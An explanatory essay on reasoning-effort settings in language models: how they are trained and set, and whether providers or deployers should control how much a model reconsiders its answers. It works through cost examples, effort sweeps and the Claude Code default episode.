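# Should deployers be able to adjust how much a reasoning model reconsiders its answers?

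## What the settings do and who controls them

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write intermediate reasoning before its final answer. OpenAI's o1 made the design popular in 2024, and most large language models now use it. According to OpenAI's developer guide, the intermediate text, or reasoning trace, ranges from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens (the words and word fragments a model reads and writes). Tokens cost money and take time, so the companies that sell these models offer an effort setting, usually running from low to max, that controls how much work the model puts into a response.

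The provider is the company that trains the model and offers it to others, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do. The deployer is the organisation that uses the model in a product or service, such as a hospital with a triage assistant. The end user is the person who types the question. Today the deployer usually picks the effort level, which influences how much the model reconsiders. Reconsidering means going back over an answer or step already reached, whether unprompted or on instruction. One view is that the deployer should keep this choice, because it knows the task and pays for the tokens. Another is that the provider should set limits that no deployer can change. A third is that the level should be set for each question by a rule, instead of by the deployer or the provider.

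### Where re-checking comes from

*Gemini thinking*, a page of Google's developer documentation, includes a small puzzle that shows what a trace is for. Alice, Bob and Carol each have a different house, and the houses are red, green and blue. Alice's house isn't red, Bob's isn't green, and Carol's is neither red nor green. A trace might start by giving Alice the blue house, then notice that the clues allow Carol only that one, and continue with "Wait, let me reconsider." It would then give Carol the blue house, Alice the green and Bob the red, and might finish by checking this answer against the clues. In Google's sample output for this puzzle, the reasoning takes 297 tokens and the answer 171.

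The turn at "Wait" and the closing run through the clues are both reconsideration. They are also self-verification, in which the model checks its work using only its own judgement. An external check tests the answer without relying on that judgement, for example by running a short program over all six arrangements of the houses or, in a clinic, by consulting the patient's record. The fix rate of reconsideration is the share of wrong first answers that it corrects, and its break rate is the share of right first answers that it makes wrong. Reconsideration may also be rationalization, which is reasoning that defends an answer already chosen and so could not have changed it.

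No engineer had to write a rule telling models to say "wait". The machine-learning author Raschka, in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, traces the habit to reinforcement learning on checkable answers, which the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek described in January 2025 for its model R1. The model writes attempts at a problem in mathematics or programming. A program then marks the final answer, using a symbolic maths checker or a set of software tests, and gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training makes the kind of text that earned the reward more likely next time. DeepSeek added a second, simpler reward for putting the reasoning between an opening and a closing tag, so that software could separate it from the answer:

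R_total = R_accuracy + R_format

DeepSeek did not reward the model for the content of its reasoning trace. It also tried scoring the intermediate steps, but found that this did not help. The model still learned to write out explanations, abandon approaches and correct itself. R1-Zero, a weaker variant, learned this from reinforcement learning alone, without first being trained on worked examples of reasoning.

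On this account, models learned to re-check their work because doing so led to more correct answers in mathematics and code. Training rewarded any text that made a correct final answer more likely, even if a passage that read like a check did no checking. Re-checking may not help as much in medicine, where few answers can be marked automatically.

Deployers can rarely read a model's full reasoning. OpenAI bills for reasoning tokens but returns only a summary of them, and only on request. Google also returns just the final answer unless the developer asks for summaries. According to AWS's *Adaptive thinking*, Anthropic's Claude models on Amazon's cloud return an empty reasoning block by default, and some models return no reasoning text even when the developer requests a summary. By contrast, the French company Mistral returns the full reasoning from its Mistral Small model whenever the setting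 is "high", according to its *Adjustable*.

### Five controls

Developers have at least five ways to change how much a model works on a question. These are easy to confuse because most of them change the trace's length.

The effort level is the broadest setting. According to *Effort*, Anthropic's guide to it, the level affects every token in the response, including the reasoning, the visible text and calls to outside tools. It works even when the model does no separate reasoning.

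On some models, deployers can also turn thinking (which providers also call "reasoning") on or off. With Qwen3, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, the software turns thinking off by inserting an empty reasoning section at the start of the response, so the model goes straight to its answer. On some OpenAI models, deployers can set effort to "none". Anthropic keeps the switch separate from the effort setting, so a deployer can run Claude Haiku 5.5 at high effort with thinking off, though on several newer Claude models nobody can turn thinking off.

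A hard token limit stops the text at a fixed length, whatever the model is doing. Google describes its limit as a cutoff that its infrastructure enforces, which doesn't change how the model allocates its reasoning. If the limit falls in the middle of the reasoning trace, the deployer gets a truncated or empty answer and still pays for the reasoning. OpenAI advises developers to leave room for at least 25,000 tokens when they start out. With some open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, the software can instead close the trace at the limit and make the model answer from the reasoning it has done so far. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, measured how stopping a model this way affects its accuracy. On 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test across many subjects, Qwen3-14B scored 50.4% without reasoning, 60.0% when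 stopped at 512 tokens, 70.8% at 2,048, 76.6% at 8,192, and 76.8% when allowed to finish.

Deployers can also use plain instructions, such as writing "check your answer before replying" into the prompt. Someone who runs an open-weight model can also append a cue such as "Wait" where the trace would have ended, to make the model continue. These methods let a deployer ask directly for a second look, which an effort level does not, but they are imprecise. When Carlon and colleagues told Qwen3-14B to be concise and announced a token limit, its traces became 12 to 17% shorter, but the size of the limit hardly mattered. As the announced limit rose from 512 to 16,384 tokens, the median trace on a set of graduate-level science questions grew from about 3,740 tokens to 3,925.

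The last control is the number of passes. A deployer can put the same question to the model several times and take the majority answer, a method Raschka calls self-consistency. Because each pass starts afresh, the model is not strictly reconsidering its answer, as it would be if the deployer fed the first answer back and asked for a review. OpenAI sells a related option called pro mode, in which the model does more work for each answer and OpenAI charges for all of it. Developers set it independently of the effort level.

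### How a model learns its effort levels

A label such as "low" has an effect only because the provider trained the model to respond to it. Raschka describes two ways of doing so, which a provider can combine. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from examples that pair each label with answers whose reasoning has the desired length. In reinforcement learning, the provider charges for length and varies the price with the label. Thinking Machines Lab used the charging method for its open-weight model Inkling, whose effort setting is a number between 0 and 1. The company has not published the formula, but in Raschka's reconstruction it amounts to something like this:

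reward = correctness − λ(e) × number of tokens

Here e is the requested effort and λ(e) is the penalty per token, which is high when the effort is low. As an invented example, suppose that re-checking an answer takes 2,000 tokens. At a penalty of 0.0001 per token, the re-check reduces the reward by 0.2, so it is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 20 percentage points. At a tenth of that penalty, the threshold falls to 2 points. A model trained under both penalties should learn to skip many re-checks at low effort and keep them at high effort. But the formula doesn't target reconsideration specifically, since it applies the same penalty per token to a plan, a long calculation or an attempt by another method.

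The Chinese company Moonshot used a harsher rule for its open-weight model Kimi K3. On simple checkable tasks, a correct response scored 1 and a wrong one 0, but a response that ran over its token budget scored −1. Moonshot trained nine specialist models this way, one for each combination of three effort levels and three kinds of work, then trained a single model to reproduce the behaviour of all nine.

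After training, the chosen level generally reaches the model as text. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models receive a line such as "Reasoning effort: high" in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the user's question. Kimi K3 receives a sentence in the prompt, and DeepSeek V4 has a special instruction for its highest mode. Raschka points out that pasting that instruction into another model would not have the same effect, because the behaviour comes from how DeepSeek V4 was trained. OpenAI has not disclosed how its commercial models receive the level, but Raschka presumes that they work like gpt-oss. Anthropic warns developers that the main effort value shapes the model's prompt and that changing it can invalidate stored copies of earlier text, which suggests a similar mechanism.

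The effect of the effort label depends on the question. In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, Hu and Wang (2026) ran two gpt-oss models at three effort levels on six kinds of reasoning task. On arithmetic, the average trace was almost the same length at low and high effort, and even on tasks with longer traces the differences were modest. They conclude that the setting acts as an upper limit on tokens, while training has already fixed how the model distributes them between easy and hard problems. Their problems came from psychology experiments and many were simple, which may explain part of the result, since a model has little use for extra tokens on a two-digit sum.

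Carlon and colleagues used harder questions and saw a clearer effect, mostly on when the model stopped. They interrupted high-effort runs at the length where a low- or medium-effort run had finished on its own, and asked for an answer. The interrupted runs were 14.5 to 26.3 percentage points less accurate than the lower-effort runs. At 512 tokens, most of the gap arose because the lower-effort runs had already finished, and high effort could still reach higher accuracy if it ran to the end. Both studies tested open models that OpenAI released in 2025, so they are better evidence for how such a setting can work than for what "high" does on a commercial model today.

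### The controls on current models

The values below come from Anthropic's guide, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, Google's documentation and, for Kimi K3, Raschka's article.

| Provider and model | Name of the setting | Levels | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 | effort | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | high |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 | effort | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium |
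| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Sol | reasoning.effort | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Terra | reasoning.effort | none, low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium |
| Google, Gemini 3.8 Flash | thinking_level | low, medium, high | medium |
| Moonshot, Kimi K3 (open-weight) | reasoning_effort | low, high, max | max |

OpenAI's recommended model for most reasoning work, GPT-6.2 Astra, has the same setting but does not accept "none". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists five levels for its predecessor, from low to max. Google opened a newer model to developers in November 2026, and its *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available for developers* (2026) presents that model as Google's strongest. Deployers should look up its levels separately, because Google has changed both the levels and the defaults from one model to the next. For example, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite defaults to "minimal", a level that Gemini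 3.8 Flash does not have.

Providers use the same words for effort levels, but the words don't refer to a common unit. "High" is the middle of five levels at Anthropic, the top of three on Gemini 3.8 Flash and the middle of three on Kimi K3. The default is max on Kimi K3 and medium on GPT-6.1 Sol. A rule that required "high effort" across providers would therefore require different things of each.

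### Signal, tool calls and recalibration

Anthropic's documentation is unusually explicit about the setting's limits, and three of its points matter to anyone who wants to regulate or lock the setting.

Claude's effort setting is "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget." At a low level, Claude still reasons about a sufficiently difficult problem, but less than it would at a higher level. According to AWS's rough scale for the Claude models on its platform, the model always thinks at "high" and above, may skip thinking for very simple queries at "medium", and skips it for simple tasks at "low". Google's *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* similarly describes Gemini's levels as relative guidelines. A deployer therefore cannot tell from the level how long the model will reason about a particular case, or whether it will reason at all. Only the token limit is a firm number, and it sets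 a maximum, so neither control guarantees a minimum amount of checking.

Effort also changes how the model uses tools. At lower levels, Claude tends to make fewer tool calls, combine several operations into one, and act without first explaining its plan. Anthropic reports that Claude Haiku 5.5, its small model for high-volume work, is more likely at low effort to skip a search, stop early or skip a check in long agent prompts. Of the three points, this seems to matter most for safety. If a medication assistant decides for itself when to look up drug interactions in a database, a deployer who lowers effort to save a few seconds may lose an external check along with some of the reasoning. Deployers can avoid this problem by using software that runs the lookup every time, whatever the model does.

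Anthropic recalibrates the effort levels between models. A given level on Claude Sonnet 5.5 does not produce the same amount of thinking as on Claude Sonnet 5, and medium effort on Sonnet 5 was roughly comparable to high effort on Sonnet 4.6. Claude Opus 4.7 followed its levels more strictly than Opus 4.6 did, especially the lower ones. The default also changed from high on Claude Opus 5 to medium on Opus 5.5, so an application that never specified a level drops to medium when its owner switches between them. AWS warns that a request that ran without thinking on Sonnet 4.6 runs with thinking on Sonnet 5, even if the deployer changes only the model.

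Anthropic advises running a new effort sweep after every model change, which means testing the same cases at each effort level to choose one. A clinic that tested Sonnet 5 at medium effort and then moves to Sonnet 5.5 at medium is therefore using an untested configuration, even though its effort setting hasn't changed.

### Effort is not the same as reconsideration

Each effort setting in the table affects more than re-checking. At higher effort, the model generates more tokens and usually makes more tool calls, and it may use these to plan, work through a calculation, compare approaches or re-check its answer. Self-verification tends to become more frequent at high effort, but as one of several changes. A model may produce a long trace without re-checking its answer, or answer briefly and then make a quick, useful check.

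The prompt is the nearest thing to a separate control. OpenAI observes that GPT-6 Astra tends to test its code thoroughly, sometimes more broadly than a small task requires. Without changing the effort level, developers can use OpenAI's suggested wording, which tells the model to repeat or widen its tests only after new changes, failures or unresolved concerns. OpenAI's general guide also advises developers to use effort for tuning, not as the main remedy for poor quality, and to state in the prompt how the model should verify its work. By contrast, AWS provides an instruction that discourages thinking unless it would meaningfully improve the answer, and warns that quality may fall as a result.

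An experiment that compares low with high effort measures the combined effect of everything the setting changes, so it cannot show how much the re-checking contributed. An experiment in which the model is told to review a finished answer isolates reconsideration, but deployers who turn up the effort setting are changing more than that.

### Who can change what

The provider makes the earliest and least visible choices. It decides which levels exist, how training shapes each one, which is the default, whether thinking can be turned off, and how much of the trace others can see. It can also set a floor below which nobody can lower a setting. A simple example is OpenAI's refusal to accept "none" on GPT-6.1 Sol.

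Within those bounds, the deployer picks the effort level and token limit for each request, writes the system prompt, and decides how many passes to pay for. On recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI, it can also change the effort level partway through a conversation. This allows laddering, in which the deployer starts at the lowest effort and raises it only when an external check fails. The deployer can also lock the level so that its own staff can't change it while the system is in use without new testing and approval.

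Companies that pass requests between a deployer and a model provider can change the effort level. Vercel runs a gateway that sends requests to several providers and translates the effort level for each. For Google's Gemini 3 models, its shared setting keeps "low" and changes every other level to "high", so a developer who asks for medium gets high unless they use Google's own option. To know which level is in force, a deployer has to check what the provider receives as well as what its own software sends.

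End users can adjust only the settings that the product offers them. GadgetBond's *Google rolls out three new thinking levels to Gemini* (2026) reported in October that Google was adding low, medium and high levels to its Gemini app in place of an older option called Extended Thinking. Google is both provider and deployer in this case, and it lets users make part of the choice. If a product has no such menu, a user can still ask for a second look by typing "are you sure?", which doesn't change the effort setting.

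Open-weight models give deployers more of this control. A deployer that runs Kimi K3 on its own machines can rewrite the prompt template, cut the reasoning trace short, append cues to prolong it, or retrain the model to change what the "low" setting does. Moonshot could enforce a minimum reasoning setting only on its own service.

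## The case for letting deployers choose

The best effort level for a job depends on how hard the job is and how bad a wrong or late answer would be. Usually only the deployer knows all of this. OpenAI's *Voice prompting*, a guide for developers of spoken assistants, tells them to adjust the level by "task complexity, latency tolerance, and failure cost" (latency is the wait for a reply). OpenAI can't look these up for each customer. The same request to sort a message by urgency might come from a shop with a late parcel or from a clinic with a patient in danger.

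In principle, the deployer can write the choice as a sum. The expected cost of one case at effort level e is:

cost(e) = price(e) + P(error at e) × cost of an error + delay(e) × cost per second

Suppose a model at low effort costs 1 cent per case, takes 2 seconds and gets 4% of cases wrong. At high effort it costs 5 cents, takes 20 seconds and gets 2% wrong. A shop uses it to answer questions about parcels, where a mistake costs 50 cents of staff time and each second of waiting costs 1 cent in lost custom. The shop's total cost is 5 cents a case at low effort and 26 cents at high. An accountant runs the same model overnight to check tax returns, where a mistake costs $200 and waiting costs nothing. The accountant's total cost is $8.01 a return at low effort and $4.05 at high. If the provider fixed one level for both, it would cost either the shop an extra 21 cents a case or the accountant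 almost $4 more a return. The provider knows the price and the typical delay, but not how much an error or a second of delay costs each customer.

Google's models adjust their reasoning to the complexity of a request, but Google still lets developers override this when they have latency constraints or want deeper reasoning than usual. This override is useful because a request rarely shows how much harm a delay would cause, even though it often contains clues to how difficult it is.

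### When delay is a hazard

Most tests of language models ignore the time a model takes, because nothing in the test changes while it reasons. *Win Fast or Lose Slow* (2025) was an early attempt to measure the trade-off between speed and quality, using simulated high-frequency trading and a fighting game. For *The World Won't Wait* (2026), Pan, Li and colleagues built 180 tasks from six types of game, including Mario, Snake and Tetris, that can either pause while the model responds or keep running. They compared GPT-6.1 Sol at medium effort, which took about 19 seconds per reply, with Jev, a model that picks from a list of legal moves in about half a second. GPT-6.1 Sol did better in five of the six types when the games paused, but when they kept running it averaged 1.51 out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.51. In one game of Snake, turning left was safe when the model received the state of the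 board, but the reply took 824 milliseconds and the snake moved every 667. The snake had already moved down by the time the turn took effect, and the turn killed it.

*Beyond Scaling* (2026) reports a similar reversal in competitive games, where the models that led with unlimited time lost their advantage under a running clock. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) finds that current agents do poorly even in simple real-time settings, so it proposes training reasoning agents under time pressure.

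These results only partly support the argument from delay. Pan and colleagues compared two different models, so they did not show that GPT-6.1 Sol would have done better at low effort. Speed alone did not guarantee a high score, since the models that answered in under a second scored anywhere from 1.65 to 16.62. Few services change as fast as a game of Snake, but how long an answer stays useful varies between services, and the organisation that runs a service is best placed to know this.

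A caller who hears nothing for 19 seconds may think the line is dead, so OpenAI suggests starting most voice services at low effort. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, written for the earlier GPT-5.5, lists voice among the common uses of the "none" setting. Lower effort may reduce quality, however. According to OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API*, its voice model GPT-Realtime-2 scored 15.2% higher than its predecessor on a test of audio intelligence. OpenAI obtained that score at high effort, while the model's default is low, which gives deployers a reason to measure how much quality they lose at lower levels.

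OpenAI gives "critical triage" as an example of work for xhigh, the voice model's top level. That is reasonable for a hospital sorting referrals, where a patient loses nothing by waiting another minute. But if a caller reports that someone has stopped breathing, the ambulance should leave before the model has finished a long trace. Both jobs are triage, and only the deployer knows which one the model is doing.

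Deployers can also do slow reasoning in advance. In another experiment, Pan and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol study Jev's failures between games, test corrections while the games were paused, and write instructions for Jev to follow. After two rounds, Jev's average rose from 13.51 to 24.19, although GPT-6.1 Sol took no part in live play. An emergency desk could use high effort to draft and test its call scripts, and low effort during calls.

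### What the providers advise

Anthropic recommends starting Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, which already provides most of the gain in capability. It advises deployers to move up to xhigh for their hardest long-running work if they have measured a gain, and down to medium or low where their own tests show that quality holds. The recommended starting point varies with the model and the job. For chat on Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic suggests medium or low. On Claude Opus 4.7, the top level can lead to overthinking in some less demanding tasks.

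OpenAI's advice is similar. Its *Deployment checklist* recommends GPT-6.2 Sol at medium effort for most work, low for jobs such as extracting data or routing requests, and medium or high for diagnosing a problem or writing a plan. OpenAI advises using xhigh or max only when tests on representative cases show a gain that justifies the extra time and cost. It tells deployers to compare success rate, delay, tokens used and cost per successful task.

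That last measure, cost per success, can be misleading because it counts a failure only as wasted tokens, which may be acceptable for the shop but not for the clinic. Suppose one level costs 1 cent a case and succeeds 90% of the time, while another costs 5 cents and succeeds 99% of the time. The first costs 1.1 cents per success and the second 5.1 cents, but the first fails ten times as often.

Google mostly matches levels to kinds of work. Its *What's new in Gemini 3.5 Flash* recommends minimal for quick factual answers, low for coding and agent tasks with fewer steps, medium for most tasks and high for the hardest. Google lowered the default from high to medium with that model and told developers switching to it to test their prompts and "verify quality, speed, and cost". Google gives less detail than Anthropic on when to choose a lower level. It also varies its defaults by use. According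 to Google's *Thinking*, the general model Gemini 4 Argon defaults to medium, while a version for cybersecurity work defaults to high.

Anthropic's version of this view is the most demanding, because Anthropic asks deployers to have evidence before they raise or lower how much a model reconsiders. A deployer that lowers it only to reduce its bill isn't following that advice.

### How to run an effort sweep

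Suppose a clinic wants a model to sort patients' messages into "today", "this week" and "routine". It first collects perhaps 200 past messages for which a clinician has recorded the right category. Most should reflect the ordinary mix of messages. The clinic should also add a group of difficult and dangerous ones, and report the results for that group separately so that they don't distort the average.

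The clinic then varies only the effort level and keeps everything else fixed, including the prompt, the model version and the tools. The token limit must leave room for the longest traces, because cutting off answers at the max level would make that level look worse than it is. The clinic should also confirm that the provider receives each level as sent.

Next, the clinic runs every message several times at every level, because a model can answer the same question differently at the same setting. With three runs at each of five levels, 200 messages require 3,000 runs. The clinic can take the majority answer for each message at each level, and should note the messages on which the runs disagree.

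It then compares the levels message by message. If low effort gets 170 messages right and medium gets 180, medium may have corrected ten of low's mistakes and made no new ones. If effort had no effect, a split of ten to nothing in either direction would occur by chance only about 0.2% of the time. But the totals would be the same if medium had corrected 25 mistakes and made 15 new ones. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 15% of the time, so this result would be much weaker evidence for medium, and the 15 new mistakes would deserve a closer look.

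Finally, the clinic counts serious errors separately. Marking a routine message "this week" wastes an appointment, but a patient with chest pain could die if their message is marked "routine". If the model makes two of these dangerous errors at low effort and none at medium, the clinic should not switch to low, even if low effort produces fewer errors overall. Among the levels that pass this test, the clinic can choose based on accuracy, delay and price.

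### A sweep of Claude Opus 5

*From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can restore software that no longer runs, or rebuild engineering and business software from a public specification. The researchers checked the results with grading programs hidden from the agents. In a small additional experiment, they ran Claude Opus 5 at all five effort levels on two rebuilding tasks: the core of a business-management system (ERP), which keeps accounts and other records, and the engine of a two-dimensional drawing program (CAD).

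| Effort | ERP score | ERP cost | ERP time | CAD score | CAD cost | CAD time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | 5/5 | $1.00 | 3 min | 31/31 | $6.95 | 24 min |
| medium | 5/5 | $1.85 | 7 min | 31/31 | $8.09 | 37 min |
| high | 5/5 | $2.71 | 11 min | 31/31 | $7.09 | 32 min |
| xhigh | 5/5 | $4.37 | 18 min | 31/31 | $13.36 | 52 min |
| max | 5/5 | $4.79 | 24 min | 31/31 | $15.93 | 76 min |

The scores did not change. On the business system, cost rose with each level, and the max level cost almost five times as much as low and took seven times as long. On the drawing engine, high was cheaper than medium, though max still cost 2.3 times as much as low. There was only one result for each level, so the lower cost at high may be due to chance.

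A deployer with only this table would choose low effort. Liu and colleagues warn against concluding that effort doesn't matter, because Opus 5 already had full marks on both tasks at its default level, so both were too easy to show any benefit from more effort. The researchers had chosen the drawing engine because Opus 5 seemed to fail 2 of that task's 31 checks, which would have left room for improvement. But it seemed to fail the same two checks at all five levels, and the researchers found that the grading program was wrong about both.

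The experiment does show that extra effort can be expensive without improving results. If a deployer tests several effort levels on a fair sample of its work and the model gets full marks at low effort, lowering the setting is reasonable. But if its staff happened to pick easy cases, full marks don't show how the model would do on hard ones.

The same study shows why the preparation matters. Before the sweep, the researchers confirmed that the effort setting was reaching the provider and that each level produced a different request. With another model, GLM-5.3 flash, they had put an output limit in a field that the provider accepted but ignored, so the early runs had no limit. Results also varied between runs. Claude Fable 5.1, the strongest model in the restoration tasks, rebuilt the molecular-graphics program PyMOL in only two of six recorded runs, so a single run would not have shown how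 reliably it could do the task.

### Deployers without good tests

The main objection to deployer control is that a sweep needs cases with known right answers, and many deployers have none. In *GPT-5 Reasoning Effort Impact on Agent Performance*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer wanted to make a research assistant faster by lowering its effort from medium to low or minimal. They had experimented with the setting but asked whether others had evidence of how it affects performance. This is only one post, but it shows how deployers can know exactly how much a delay hurts their product without knowing how many errors a faster setting would add.

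Deployers that do have tests may have faulty ones. Liu and colleagues found 28 defects in their own grading programs, and they had at first blamed the model for all but one. Of the 28, 24 rejected correct work and two accepted wrong work. One of those two was a rule that gave full marks for passing at least 90% of cases, so a circuit design with a proven error got full marks for passing 12 out of 13. A clinic that set a 90% threshold for urgent messages would make the same mistake.

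Even a sound test can be too small to catch rare, grave errors. If a model makes a grave error once in 1,000 messages, a test of 200 messages has only an 18% chance of containing one. Suppose lowering the effort doubles the rate to two in 1,000. The sweep would more likely than not find no grave errors at either level, but at a clinic that handles 50,000 messages a year, the model would make about 50 more of them. Repeating the same 200 messages helps little if the errors occur on unusual messages that the clinic didn't include. A safety test therefore needs many more cases than a test of average quality.

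Defenders of deployer control can reply that the provider doesn't have the clinic's messages either, so giving the provider control wouldn't produce the missing evidence. A deployer can build a test over time from past records with known outcomes and from mistakes its staff report. Until then, Anthropic's advice implies staying at the recommended starting level, although users who keep the default then depend on the provider's judgement.

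This reply works better for the shop than for the clinic. The shop's losses come mostly from common, minor mistakes, which a sweep of 200 cases can measure fairly well. The clinic's largest expected loss may come from an error too rare to appear in its sweep. The clinic knows better than the provider how much harm that error would do, but it may not know any better how often the error would occur at each effort level.

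## The case for limits that deployers cannot change

The case for fixed limits starts from the fact that the person harmed by an error often has no say over the effort setting. A deployer that weighs price, delay and errors will normally count only the harm an error does to the deployer. If a clinic's model marks a heart attack as routine, the clinic may face a complaint or a lawsuit, but the patient may die. The patient didn't choose the setting, probably didn't know it existed, and gained nothing from the few cents it saved.

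### Who bears the error

Suppose a health-advice app runs a model that costs 1 cent a question at low effort and gets 4% of answers wrong. At high effort, it costs 5 cents and gets 2% wrong. Each wrong answer costs the app's owner $1 in refunds and lost subscriptions, and costs the user $100 on average. Ignoring delay, the owner's expected cost is 5 cents a question at low effort and 7 cents at high, so the owner picks low. If users' losses are included, the expected cost is $4.05 a question at low effort and $2.07 at high. An effort sweep would not change the owner's choice, because low effort saves the owner money even when both error rates are known exactly. Society could make the owner pay for users' losses, as liability law sometimes does, or a provider could remove the low setting.

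An owner who reduces reconsideration also sees the token savings on the next bill, but may not discover a rare, serious error for months. Even then, nobody may trace the error to the setting.

Testing is another reason for fixed limits. A provider may publish a result obtained at one effort level and sell the model at all of them, as OpenAI did with its voice model GPT-Realtime-2. A hospital that approves a model based on its results at high effort has no evidence of how well it performs at low effort.

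### Who argues for limits

Few writers argue outright for effort limits that deployers cannot change. *LLM Code Smells* (2026), a catalogue of bad habits in software that calls language models, comes closest. It counts leaving the effort level unset as a defect and recommends higher effort for high-risk or safety-critical tasks, but developers remain free to ignore the advice. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) calls effort a credence good, meaning buyers can't judge what they got even after using it. The paper asks providers to specify what each level controls, which would inform deployers without restricting them.

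*RADE* (2026) proposes a framework for routing requests to processing that uses more or less compute. It treats a router as a safety policy, because the router determines which requests receive which "level of competence, evidence, and oversight." The framework allows a moderate rate of serious failure in a research assistant, whose users can often check the answers, but only a very low rate in an agent that takes irreversible actions. By that standard, the case for limits that deployers can't change is strongest where the person affected can't check the answer or undo the result.

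Existing rules on AI computing power offer little help. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), governments and companies designed them for training, and they typically include no assumptions about the computing a model uses when it answers.

The evidence for limits therefore has to come mostly from practice. MasterControl, whose quality-management software serves more than 1,200 companies in life sciences and other regulated fields, treats any new model version, graphics processor or inference engine (the software that runs the model) as a change to a validated system. *Inference Validation for Regulated AI* (2026) explains that regulators expect documented evidence that a company tested such a change against set criteria before using it. Effort isn't on MasterControl's list, but it affects how the model answers, so the same reasoning should apply. For industrial plants, *A Tutorial on Autonomous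 Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) recommends fixing the model version, logging it with every decision, and replaying recorded faults at each update. The operator accepts an update only if a separate validator approves the model's responses.

In both examples, the organisation that uses the model locks its own system. A provider's limit would also bind deployers that don't want one.

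### The Claude Code default

In February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, its agent for programmers, with effort set to high by default. Some users complained that the model occasionally thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default to medium. According to *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic's internal tests had shown "slightly lower intelligence with significantly less latency" at medium on most tasks. Medium also made users' allowances last longer.

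Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added notices at startup and a visible effort selector, and brought back the keyword "ultrathink", which requests high effort for the next turn. Most users still kept the medium default. On 7 April Anthropic reversed the change, after users said they would rather start at high effort and lower it for simple tasks. It now calls the March decision "the wrong tradeoff." A blog post by Gaugr says the reversal first covered only developers paying by usage and several enterprise plans, so it may have been gradual.

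Two other faults occurred in the same period. From 26 March to 10 April, a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for more than an hour. From 16 to 20 April, Claude Code's system prompt included a new instruction to keep responses short, which lowered scores by 3% on one of Anthropic's evaluations. Neither fault involved the effort setting, and either could have made the model seem worse at any effort level.

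These faults can't explain complaints from the first three weeks of March, but the lower default may not explain all of them either. Stella Laurenzo, a director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, examined 6,852 session files, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*. Laurenzo found that in late February, before the default changed, the model began to read less before editing code. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, disputed the main conclusion. He said that one change cited in the analysis had only hidden the reasoning, according to VentureBeat's *Is Anthropic nerfing Claude?* Anthropic's account gives no figure for how much quality users lost to the lower effort alone.

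Accounts also differ on how openly Anthropic told users. Nolan (2026) wrote in Fortune's *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* that Anthropic had made the change "quietly", and that many users complained the company hadn't highlighted it. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the changelog had listed it. In that entry, which NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.68* reproduces, Anthropic told Max and Team subscribers that medium effort was "the sweet spot between speed and thoroughness" and that they could change the setting at any time, but did not mention the slightly lower test results. In *Issue*, a discussion on the forum Hacker News, Cherny wrote that a dialog had announced the change and let users opt out, and that Claude Code had displayed the effort level the first few times they opened it.

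Both accounts could be accurate. A programmer at a terminal probably saw the dialog, but a company running Claude Code in an automated pipeline may not have. One user quoted by InfoQ warned that a drop in quality in such a pipeline goes unnoticed "until 3 tasks downstream." Nolan also reported in mid-April that Pro subscribers using the desktop app or Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for office work, could not change the default.

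Supporters of fixed limits can point out that most users left the setting alone even after several notices, so Anthropic's default effectively decided for them. Being able to raise the effort does little for people who never do it. But in this case Anthropic lowered the default effort, and its tests had not shown how much users would mind. If Anthropic had locked the setting at medium, nobody could have returned to high while it reconsidered. A floor at high would have prevented the drop, but Anthropic would have had to set that floor itself when it wanted to move users off high.

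The episode also complicates the argument about cost, because on a flat monthly plan the provider pays for any extra tokens within the user's allowance and so has a motive to lower effort too. Many users suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power, but Anthropic denied to Axios that this was the reason (*Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users*, 2026). Users could not check whether their suspicion was right.

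A smaller mistake at OpenAI shows that a setting can provide less reasoning without changing its name. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened the Standard and Light thinking times for GPT-5.2 in ChatGPT because it had observed that users preferred faster replies. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the update also shortened the Extended setting by accident, and OpenAI restored it on 4 February. For 25 days, people who had chosen longer reasoning got less of it. A rule requiring the Extended setting would not have protected them.

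### Limits already in force

Providers already limit when deployers can turn thinking off. Thinking is always on in Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and a request to turn it off on Opus 5.5 returns an error at every effort level. On Claude Opus 5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, deployers can turn thinking off at high effort or below, but the same request fails at xhigh or max. Claude Code is stricter than Anthropic's developer service. In Claude Code, turning thinking off has no effect on Haiku 5.5 at any effort level, according to Anthropic's *Settings reference*.

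Anthropic gives no safety reason for these limits. It describes effort as the main control over how much the model reasons and what a request costs. The limits don't guarantee that the model will reconsider its answers, since a deployer that can't turn off thinking on Opus 5.5 can still run the model at low effort.

A deployer whose request fails with an error at least learns that a limit exists. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026), which tested models from several providers, found that Gemini 3 instead accepts a request containing only its outdated token-budget setting and applies the default level without an error. A deployer could believe it had set a large budget when the model was using the default. Any provider that introduces a floor should therefore reject requests below it, so that deployers learn about the floor during testing.

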